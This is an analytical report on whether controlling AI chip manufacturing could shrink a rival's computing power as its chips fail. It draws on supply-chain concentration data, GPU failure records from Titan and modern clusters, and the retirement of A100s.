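# Could control of chip factories starve rivals of AI computing power as their chips wear out?

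## The question, the supply chain and the three ways a chip leaves service

AI chips are processors built for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its successors are the best known, and Google, Amazon and others design their own. Thousands of these chips work together in a data centre, and nobody builds a leading AI system without them. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them.

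AI chips therefore have many owners but very few makers. Could whoever controls the factories reverse the spread of AI computing power by declining to replace chips as they wear out, and how many years would that take? In this report, the controller is the state, company or coalition that can decide who receives advanced chips and the machines that make them. A rival is any state, company or group to which the controller denies replacements.

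How widely chips are distributed matters most to people who worry that one actor could take a permanent lead in AI. If many states and companies own chips, each can train its own systems, run models published by others, and reject terms it dislikes. The leader then has to keep competing to stay ahead. Without their own chips, the others have much less bargaining power.

Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic have rented the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies. Developers that rent are easier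 to cut off than those that own their chips, because the cloud company only has to let the contract lapse.

Getting chips back from someone who owns them is much harder, because the chips are in other people's buildings and under other governments' laws. Some would also be hard to find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have carried hundreds of thousands of chips' worth of computing power into China, and a controller would have to locate those chips before it could collect them. Buying chips back would mean outbidding owners who already want more than they can get, and seizing them would mean using police or soldiers on someone else's territory.

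Refusing to supply replacements requires none of that. The controller only has to stop shipping chips. Every chip eventually fails, so in principle the rival's computing power would slowly drain away. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends something close to this. It would withhold powerful chips from China to maximise the American advantage in the short term, and chipmaking machines to maximise it in the long term. But an advantage can widen while the rival's own stock of chips is still growing. People debating chip controls often confuse falling behind with losing computing power. A rival whose stock grows more slowly than the controller's falls behind but keeps the abilities it has, while one whose stock shrinks loses some of them.

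### What goes into an AI chip, and who makes it

A chip begins as a design. Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. Google came second by volume. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files that specify the physical layout. The designer sends those files to a fab, a factory that makes chips.

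The fab uses light to print the layout onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon typically 300 millimetres across. This printing is called lithography, and the densest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns. The fab then cuts the wafer into dies, and the die that does the arithmetic is called the logic die. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication.

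Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic die and supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. It is the most expensive part of the chip, at 63% of component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 breakdown, up from 52% in early 2024. The last big step is packaging, which joins the logic die and the memory on a shared base. Leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

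Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in all of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, where one firm does close to 90% of the work, scores 8,100. HBM scores 4,174. Three equal memory makers would score 3,333, so the three are somewhat unequal, but none is close to a monopoly.

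Withholding HBM or CoWoS packaging would affect almost only AI chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Fabs make phone processors and much else on the same production lines as AI dies, so a controller that wanted to refuse only AI orders at the fab would have to tell a rival's AI dies from its phone dies.

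How soon a cutoff reduces deliveries also depends on where in the supply chain it happens. TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. If a fab stopped taking a rival's orders, deliveries would continue for about four months, compared with about two if the stop came at packaging. Withholding lithography machines works far more slowly because a fab can keep making chips with the machines it already has, so at first it mostly limits expansion.

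Refusing a customer also costs the controller's side unusually little revenue at the moment. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, so when a seller turns one buyer away, another takes the order, and the chips go to the controller's side.

No single actor controls the whole supply chain. ASML is Dutch, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron and Nvidia are American. TSMC is Taiwanese, although it is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. A controller needs every link to keep making chips for itself, but it can deny them to a rival with only one, if every supplier at that link cooperates. For HBM, that means three companies under two governments. The realistic controller is therefore a coalition whose members stand to lose sales and don't always agree on how much to withhold.

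The rival may also control parts of the supply chain. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and Akimitsu gives that market a concentration score of close to 9,800, nearly as high as EUV lithography's. China also has a partial substitute for the existing chain. Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and these chips made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. That chain would remain in place if TSMC and the memory makers refused to supply China.

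### Broken, uneconomic or outclassed

A chip in a data centre can leave service because it breaks. The annual failure rate is the share of working chips that stop working for good in a year. Some of these failures come from manufacturing defects or accidents, and others from wear-out, which is physical damage that builds up slowly with use, heat and time. Only operators' failure records can show how high the rate is.

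A chip can also leave service while it still works, because it costs more to run than it earns. Each generation does more computation per unit of electricity. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much per watt as the A100, from 2020. As newer chips push down the market price of computing, the owner of an old one eventually does better to unplug it and give its space and power to something faster. But this happens only because the owner, or its competitors, can get newer chips. A blockade that cut a rival off from them ought to lengthen the working life of the chips it already has, because some that it would have scrapped would still be worth the electricity to run.

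A chip can also drop out of frontier training while it still works and earns more than it costs to run, because it is too weak to compete. In March 2025 Epoch AI measured, for leading AI chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, the time from each chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model that developers trained with it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5. These figures reflect what developers chose while better chips were on sale, not how long the chips physically last, and the older chips go on doing other work. A rival with no better chips on offer could keep training on old ones by running more of them for longer, which would use more electricity.

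Obsolescence is the word for both of these last cases, where newer chips have made a working chip not worth running or not useful for a given task. It matters a great deal to a company in a competitive market. It does not by itself take any computing power away from a rival who has nothing better to buy. Breakage does, which gives a simple piece of bookkeeping for a rival's installed stock, meaning all the AI chips in its possession that still work:

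**next year's stock = this year's stock − failures + home production + leakage**

Home production is the chips the rival makes in its own fabs. Leakage is the chips it gets despite the controller's refusal to supply them, through smuggling or gaps in the rules. Suppose a rival owns a million chips and 5% of them fail each year (an illustrative figure). It loses 50,000 in the first year, so it needs 50,000 new chips from home production and leakage combined to keep its stock constant. This break-even production equals the annual failure rate times the installed stock. If the rival gets more than that, its stock grows even if the controller keeps refusing to supply it.

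That line has no term for obsolescence, so a ten-year-old chip counts toward the stock at its own modest speed until it fails.

### How much computing power there is, and how new it is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and an A100 as a little under a third of one.

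This measures specifications on paper. It leaves out memory, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data gets the same rating as one that never waits. It also leaves out software and the links between chips, so a chip with poor programming tools scores as well as one with mature tools. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while capacity in plain 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A rival stuck with old chips therefore probably falls behind faster at running agents than a comparison in H100e would suggest.

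Subject to those warnings, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This matches the count of 20 million chips only because the average chip sold happened to be about as powerful as an H100. Chips take weeks or months to go from the seller into a working data centre, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e were running. The total had tripled during the year.

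Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, it grew about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the cumulative total will end the year somewhat above 50 million H100e. This extrapolation is rough because most of the ranges in the sales database span a factor of about two, and the database covers only the five largest chip designers.

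A stock that triples every year is always young. If it multiplies by *g* each year, and ignoring failures, the share that its owners bought in the last *n* years is

1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

With *g* at 3, two-thirds of the stock is less than a year old and almost nine-tenths is less than two years old. With *g* at 2.5, the shares are 60% and 84%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, in which Nvidia and Google together sold about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023, about 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped more than those two years' combined sales in the third quarter of 2026.

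Growth therefore hides chip failures. Epoch AI does not subtract failed chips from its totals, but this hardly matters yet. Even if all those chips from 2022 and 2023 had already failed, the world would have had 18.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, rather than the 20 million in Epoch AI's tally.

Growth also means that a rival cut off from new chips loses its share of the world's computing power much faster than it loses the computing power itself. Suppose a rival with 10% of the world's computing power is cut off completely, and over the next year 5% of its chips fail while everyone else's stock triples. Its share drops to 3.4%, but it would have dropped to 3.6% even if none of its chips had failed. Nearly all of the relative loss comes from others buying more chips, and the rival can still do 95% of what it could do before.

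The rival would also benefit from having young chips. In a stock that triples every year, the average chip is about eleven months old, so a rival that had been buying at the world's pace would enter a blockade with nearly new hardware. Huawei's customers are probably in a similar position, since You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, judged it likely that the vast majority of Ascend chips were less than two years old. If chips fail mainly from wear-out, such a stock will hold up well for the first few years and then drop, but if they fail mainly at random, it will shrink by the same percentage every year from the first day.

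## Failure records of the Titan supercomputer and of modern AI clusters

How a rival's stock of chips would shrink under a blockade depends on how many fail at random and how many fail from wear. There are physical reasons to expect both kinds of failure, but only operators' records can show the proportion of each. Most published records are hard to use for this because they count interrupted jobs or crashed servers, and the chips usually still work afterward.

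### How a chip wears out

A chip has no moving parts, but atoms do move inside it. Metal wires far thinner than a hair carry current between the transistors, and the electrons flowing through a wire slowly push its atoms downstream. Over years a gap opens in one place and metal piles up in another, until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. Engineers call this electromigration. James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out in the 1960s how long such a wire should last on average:

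**MTTF = A · j⁻ⁿ · exp(Ea / kT)**

MTTF is the mean time to failure. The current density *j* is the current divided by the wire's cross-section, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The activation energy *Ea* is roughly the energy an atom needs to break loose. The exponent *n* usually lies between 1 and 2, and *A* is a constant for a given kind of wire. Engineers measure these values by running test wires at high temperature and excess current until they break, then extrapolating to normal use, where a test could take decades.

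Suppose an owner cools a chip from 85°C to 65°C and leaves the current alone. *A* and *j* cancel, and with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts the expected life of a wire grows by a factor of

exp[(0.7 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/338.15 − 1/358.15)] = exp(1.34) ≈ 3.8

A wire that lasts ten years on average at the higher temperature would last 38 years at the lower one. The chip's lifetime increases by less than that, because something else may cause it to fail first.

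Transistors age too. The voltage that switches a transistor on also traps electric charge in the thin insulating layer beneath its gate, and as charge builds up, the transistor switches more slowly. Manufacturers allow for this by setting the clock speed below a new chip's maximum. Once ageing has used up that margin, the slowest circuits no longer finish within a clock cycle and the chip makes errors. It will often still work at a lower clock speed.

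Changes in temperature damage solder joints more than heat itself does. A chip and its board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which flexes the joints between them, and repeated flexing eventually cracks them. The number of heating cycles a joint can withstand falls roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so a joint lasts about four times as many cycles if the swing is halved. Running a chip steadily therefore wears its solder joints less than stopping and starting it.

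A stray particle from space can flip a bit stored in memory without doing lasting harm, while a deteriorating memory cell can flip it repeatedly. Error-correcting circuits repair a single flipped bit and detect when two have flipped. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of processor that Nvidia sells for AI) then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare, which each GPU can do up to 512 times. The H100s in the study held 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s but did not have more spare rows.

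Together, these mechanisms tend to produce what engineers call a bathtub curve. The failure rate starts high as units with manufacturing defects fail, stays low through a middle period when failures are mostly accidental, and climbs again as the remaining units wear out. Statisticians often describe each period with a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power β − 1. The rate falls with age if the shape parameter β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. The effect of a blockade depends heavily on when the failure rate starts to climb.

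### Titan's ageing GPUs

Titan was a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. It was the world's fastest when it launched, and most of its computing power came from 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) used service records to reconstruct the histories of those GPUs, covering more than 100,000 GPU-years, and published the data.

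The Titan study used methods from medicine, where researchers also have to estimate lifetimes when most patients are still alive at the end of a study. A Kaplan–Meier estimate starts at 100% and, at each failure, multiplies the surviving share by one minus the number of failures divided by the number of units still under observation. A GPU removed for some other reason counts as under observation until its removal. A second method, the Cox model, estimates how much a feature, such as a position near the top of a cabinet, multiplies the failure rate.

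Titan's operators had to rework its GPUs three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards. In its summary of the study, also titled *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory traced the board failures, which began in 2016, to a resistor that was corroding into silver sulphide. The resistor was among the cheapest parts on the board, and the expensive silicon next to it may have had years of use left.

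*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed records of the 19,319 GPUs that entered service before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a double-bit memory error and 1,127 by "falling off the bus", meaning the host computer lost contact with them. Both are typical signs of the failing resistor, and together they account for 22% of these older GPUs. The other 15,099 include GPUs that operators removed while they still worked, so the remaining 78% is not the share that would have survived to a given age.

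More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 GPU slots, so at least 11,000 were replacements. That is well over twice the number of recorded failures of these two types, so the laboratory apparently removed thousands of boards before they failed.

Failures clustered around an age of three and a half years. The Weibull curve that Min and colleagues fitted to the disconnections has a shape parameter of about 5, which means that a four-year-old GPU was failing at about 16 times the rate of a two-year-old one. For memory errors, they combined two curves. One, with 60% of the weight, has a shape parameter of about 7, so its failure rate rises even more steeply with age, while the other has a shape parameter of about 0.6, so its rate falls with age. The records therefore show both ends of the bathtub curve, with high failure rates in new GPUs and again in old ones, and wear-out set in early.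 Only a few of the boards installed from 2016 onward had failed by the time Titan closed, though they had also had less time to fail.

Heat explains much of why some GPUs failed before others. Each cabinet held three stacked cages, and GPUs in the warm top cage failed sooner than those in the two below. GPUs also failed earlier in cabinets near a wall, where hot air probably escaped less easily, than in cabinets beside open space. Min and colleagues also found that locations with many disconnections tended to have many memory errors (a correlation of 0.92 after allowing for position within the cabinet), as a shared cause would produce. Use also mattered. Oak Ridge's researchers found that failures correlated strongly with how the scheduler had distributed jobs around the machine.

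Dividing the 4,220 recorded failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a crude average of about 4% a year. This average combines several years with few failures and a period with many, and it would have been higher if the operators had not replaced so many boards before they failed.

This offers a controller some encouragement, because a fleet of identical boards can share a hidden defect that disables a large part of it within a year or two. If someone had refused Oak Ridge new boards in 2016, Titan would have shrunk quickly unless its staff had learned to replace resistors. They probably would have learned, since a technician with a soldering station can replace a resistor, and resistors can be made without a leading-edge fab.

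Titan's GPUs were a 2012 design with ordinary memory chips soldered around the processor, so their failure rate doesn't transfer directly to an H100. Researchers still use Titan's failure records because they have nothing better. In *SSH-Net*, Min, Wang and Chen (2026) used them to test a new method of predicting GPU lifetimes, seven years after Titan closed.

### An interruption is not a dead chip

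The most often quoted failure rate for modern AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the run, which used up to 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory beside them.

(148 + 72) / 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

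1.34% × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

The numerator, 148, is also slightly uncertain. Meta's table of interruptions lists it as 30.1% of unexpected stops, but 30.1% of the 419 stops would be 126, which would lower the annual figure to about 8%.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes one dead chip for every stop. In a large training run, all the GPUs compute a step, exchange results and start the next step together, so if one hangs for a moment, the whole run halts. Engineers then restart it, often with the same GPU. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls these hardware-operable failures and cites two measurements of how common they are. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of all failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the processes could resolve 73%. The remaining failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and a GPU that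 needs a reset is not dead either.

Interruption counts also tend to include the same bad hardware more than once. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of every interruption in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It traces 37 of the interruptions, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers. Dividing interruptions by GPUs to estimate a chip failure rate would count those seven servers as 37 dead chips.

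The same arithmetic gives very different results elsewhere. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that operators of a 504-GPU cluster logged 17 failure events in 55 days, or 22% a year. Salpekar and colleagues expect a job on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes, or 29% a year. Both rates include failures caused by network cables, software and anything else that can halt a job, so neither measures the health of the chips.

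Counting only faults in GPUs and their memory, as in the 9% calculation, gives a much lower rate for Meta's newer job. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day from all causes, or about 0.105 per GPU per year with eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPU computation caused 7.4% of them and high-bandwidth memory 22.9%, so the comparable rate is 3.2% a year, about a third of the Llama 3 figure. Adding every fault in PCIe devices (components attached to the server's internal data link) would raise it to 5%, but while some of those devices were GPUs, others were storage drives with a firmware bug. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in GPU faults to fixes for particular failure modes and to the prompt isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Isolation can also hide failed GPUs from this count, because a GPU that is automatically removed early never interrupts the job.

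*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months of operation at two other Meta clusters, with 24,000 A100s between them. Among jobs that ran on more than 128 GPUs, the larger cluster had 6.5 infrastructure failures per 1,000 servers per day and the smaller one had 2.34. The larger cluster's rate swung between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the year, which physical wear can't explain. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again in early summer 2024. A new health check also raised the recorded rate by detecting faults that had probably been there all along.

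Kokolis and colleagues found that operators swapped GPUs on the larger cluster about three times as often as on the smaller one, and they think heavier workloads may be the reason. The larger cluster trained language models, among other things, while the smaller one concentrated on computer vision and ran many single-GPU jobs. If heavier workloads are the reason, a rival that runs its chips hard could lose them several times faster than one that doesn't.

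### Counting the chips that operators replaced

Replacements indicate permanent failure better than interruptions do. Cui and colleagues report replacements for Delta, an academic system at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days, all because they would no longer boot, and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, both because of memory errors that the spare rows could no longer work around. The A100s had served about 1,100 GPU-years and the H100s about 243, so the annual replacement rates are roughly 0.4% and 0.8%.

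Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. Pooling the two groups and treating the replacements as random events gives a rate of 0.45%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 1%. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a frontier training run, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

Still, critical errors far outnumbered GPU replacements on the same machines. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 such errors over the period, more than 3,700 for every GPU that the operators had to replace. After one memory error on an H100, staff needed 19 hours to drain the server of jobs and reset the GPU, even though the fix required no new hardware.

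Memory looks like the H100's weak point. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU as on the A100, partly because the H100 has more memory, while the rest of the hardware was much more reliable. Memory was also the leading cause of interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues studied. For an owner cut off from new chips, this is a worse problem than Titan's resistor was, because the stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit inside the same package as the logic die, and replacing one is far harder than soldering a new part onto a board.

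*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed from hardware failure each month over two years, and 5% in the worst case. The most common fault was in the board that holds a server's eight GPUs. When that happened, the GPU system left the cluster until someone, usually the vendor, fixed or replaced it. If each crash meant one failed GPU, 2% of servers a month would be 3% of GPUs a year. This conversion is rough because it includes crashes from faulty main memory, in which no GPU died, and leaves out GPUs that failed without crashing their server, which IBM classed separately.

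| Source | What it counts | Published figure | As a share of GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Training stops blamed on GPUs or their memory | 220 in 54 days, 16,384 GPUs | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | The same, in a newer job | 30.3% of 2.3 stops per 1,000 servers a day | 3% |
| Kokolis and colleagues | Infrastructure failures in large jobs | 6.5 and 2.34 per 1,000 servers a day | 30% and 11% |
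| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Server crashes from hardware faults | 2% of servers a month | 3% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs replaced | 4 A100s in 895 days, 2 H100s in 146 days | 0.4% and 0.8% |

The last column converts original figures for servers at eight GPUs per server. Only the bottom row counts chips that operators gave up on.

### The claim that AI chips last three years at most

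People also cite a more pessimistic estimate than the 9% figure, that a GPU in a data centre lasts one to two years, or three at most. This estimate comes from a single source, an unnamed person whom the investment newsletter Tech Fund quoted in October 2024 and described as a senior AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. This person blamed the short life on the 60–70% utilisation typical of AI work. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported the quotation alongside the 9% derived from Llama 3, which probably helps explain why people now cite the two together. Google told the site that the comments were inaccurate and did not match its experience.

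The two figures don't support each other. If 9% of chips die each year, three-quarters are still working after three years. Delta provides a more direct test, because its operators replaced only four of its 448 A100s over the 895 days of the study. If the A100s had typically died within two years, the operators would have replaced most of them. Lighter use can't plausibly explain a hundredfold difference. Titan's GPUs did begin to fail in large numbers after about three and a half years, but one bad component was the cause, and the recorded failures amounted to less than a quarter of the older batch.

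The claim may have persisted because people confuse different meanings of a chip's "life". Companies write off the cost of servers over a set number of years, and they stop using chips for frontier training well before the chips break, but neither practice indicates when a chip will fail.

### How many chips die in a year

For the first few years of service, a defensible range for permanent failures is 0.5% to 3% a year. The low end is Delta's rate. The high end is the rate in Meta's newer job, which probably overstates permanent failures because many of the GPUs that caused stops returned to service. A rate between 1% and 2% seems most likely, because multiplying Delta's pooled rate by the threefold difference that Kokolis and colleagues found between clusters gives 1.3%. Across the full range, a rival with a million chips would need 5,000 to 30,000 new ones a year to replace those that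 fail, compared with 50,000 at the illustrative 5% used earlier.

The 5% rate is still worth keeping as a pessimistic case because it roughly matches Titan's average and allows for a shared defect or poor cooling. The 9% rate is best treated as a ceiling.

All of these rates come from machines whose owners were on good terms with their suppliers. When IBM took a GPU board out of service, the vendor usually repaired or replaced it, but under a blockade the vendor might refuse. One fault on a board could then keep eight GPUs out of service until someone else learned to repair it. Software support matters too. A driver patch ended a whole class of failures on Meta's research clusters, and Cui and colleagues partly credit Nvidia's driver upgrades for the H100's better record. Losing such updates would mostly cause more interruptions, which would make every remaining chip somewhat less productive.

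On the other hand, operators who can easily get new chips replace some that an owner without that access would keep using. Delta's staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to remap bad memory. Some of those GPUs could perhaps have kept running small jobs if the staff had marked the faulty memory as off limits and accepted occasional crashes.

Failure rates after five or six years are much less certain. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, so no example of either is ten years old yet. Designers normally aim to prevent failures from electromigration and transistor ageing for longer than a customer is likely to want the chip, which suggests that the silicon has a middle period of low failure rates lasting perhaps ten years. But they design the whole board to last as well, and at Oak Ridge resistor failures still ended that period after about three years. A blockade planned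 around wear-out would therefore depend on late-life failure rates that no one has measured for AI chips.

### What a starved owner could do

An owner who can't buy new chips has a strong reason to make the old ones last. The cheapest measure is cooling. By Black's equation, a drop of 20°C multiplies the expected life of the wiring by 3.8, and field evidence from Titan's cabinets suggests that heat shortens the life of boards too. Holding the temperature steady reduces wear on the solder. Filtering sulphur compounds out of the air would slow the kind of corrosion that damaged Titan's resistors. None of these measures reduces the amount of computing the chips do, though colder air or water takes extra electricity.

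Lower clock speeds reduce wear, but they also reduce computing output. A slower circuit needs less voltage, so power falls faster than speed, at least at first. If the current density in the wires drops by 20% and *n* is 2, electromigration takes about 1.6 times as long. Combined with 20°C of cooling, the factor is about 6. But running 20% slower immediately loses a fifth of the computing, as much as would be lost after eleven years of failures at 2% a year. For an owner of young chips, that makes sense only if it expects severe wear-out later. Heavy throttling is even less worthwhile. When a faulty power supply at IBM forced a server to cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, it computed roughly three times more slowly, so speed fell slightly more than power did.

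Keeping spares involves a similar trade-off. A stored chip carries no current, so its wires and transistors hardly age if the owner keeps it dry. Suppose an owner of 1,000 chips runs 900 and stores 100. At a failure rate of 2% a year, it loses 18 chips annually and can keep all 900 places filled for five and a half years. But it gives up a tenth of its computing power from the start, when the chips are worth most. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve for a different reason. A big training job needs a fixed number of GPUs, so a healthy server has to be ready when one drops out.

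Operators can salvage parts without giving up any computing power. Two GPU boards that failed from different faults may have enough good parts between them to make one working board. In many servers the GPUs are modules that plug into a larger board, so a technician can move working modules from a broken server into others that need them. If salvage and repair saved half the chips that operators now write off, a 2% failure rate would fall to 1%. Repair shops in China already do this sort of work on Nvidia chips. But they can't repair the silicon inside the chip package. The H100's failures are mostly in memory inside the package, so a smaller share of them may be repairable than at Oak Ridge.

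When one chip fails, software can keep the others working. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system for Huawei's cloud, which serves language models on hundreds of the company's Ascend chips at a time. When a chip fails, the system moves its users' requests to other chips and rebuilds the connections without it. On 80 chips this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 for a full restart. The large models it serves consist of many sub-networks called experts, and a DeepSeek model lost little accuracy even without the experts on one chip in 32. For training, Salpekar and colleagues split a job over 98,000 GPUs into groups that can fail and restart separately. They calculate that this raises the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80%. A rival with ageing, unreliable chips would gain more from such methods than Meta or Huawei does today.

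Chips in people's homes should wear most slowly. A gaming card used for two hours a day runs for 730 hours a year, a twelfth as long as a data-centre GPU in continuous service, so its wiring ages less in ten years than an H100's does in one. Its solder fares relatively worse, because each session heats and cools it again. Consumer cards can run smaller models, but they are poor substitutes for training large ones because they have much less memory than an H100 and lack the fast links that join thousands of GPUs into one machine.

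## The A100: when a working chip stops being worth running

If 1% to 2% of chips fail each year and wear-out comes late, nearly nine in ten still work after eight years. Owners will therefore retire most chips while they still work. Nvidia's A100 is the best example to follow because it came out in 2020 and has since been used to train leading models and serve them to users, and is now cheap to rent.

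### From frontier training to cheap rental

OpenAI built ChatGPT on A100s and launched it in November 2022, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The H100 arrived the following March, and developers then moved their largest training runs to it. Such moves can take years. Epoch AI measured chips' frontier lifespans, the time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years for recent designs.

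Epoch AI's researchers counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation at publication. They excluded any chip design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because it might still be used to train another. Among recent chips, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models on the same design were shorter than seven months. Twelve designs remained after the exclusion. Five were recent, from the V100 onward, and the seven older ones had a median of 2.6 years.

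The A100 counted as finished under the seven-month rule, so its last frontier model must have come out by about August 2024, a little over four years after Nvidia announced the chip.

With only five recent designs, the median is the lifespan of the one in the middle. The researchers couldn't rule out that nine frontier models with unknown hardware would have changed the results. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the lifespans slightly too long, but leaving out chips still in use tends to make them too short. Lifespans are measured from when a design goes on sale, so an A100 bought in 2022 was only about two years old when the design dropped out of frontier training.

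The A100's owners had plenty of other work for it, mainly inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 except when one failed. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) quotes his reason: "'Cause there's still demand for it." Some of that demand comes from scientific computing, which needs more numerical precision than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, provide. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reported a second exception, for servers at the end of their life, which would weaken the claim. AWS launched its A100 service in 2020, so even its oldest A100s had run for little more than five years.

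Google has kept some chips longer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes the investment research firm Alpine Macro, which noted that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilisation. Chips of that age would be the TPU v2 or v3. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the rated performance per watt of each generation. Ironwood, from 2025, delivers about 29 times as much as the v2 and 16 times as much as the v3. Half of that gain comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which the old chips lack, but even in 16-bit work Ironwood is about 15 times as efficient as the v2 and 8 times as efficient as the v3. If an efficiency gap were enough to force a chip out, Google would have retired these years ago. However, full utilisation only means that the chips are busy, and Google might still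 earn more by replacing them.

Cloud companies eventually retire chips that still work. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives three Nvidia examples: the K80, which left Google's and Microsoft's clouds at about seven years old; the V100, which Microsoft retired at eight; and the P100, which Google shut off at nine, in September 2026.

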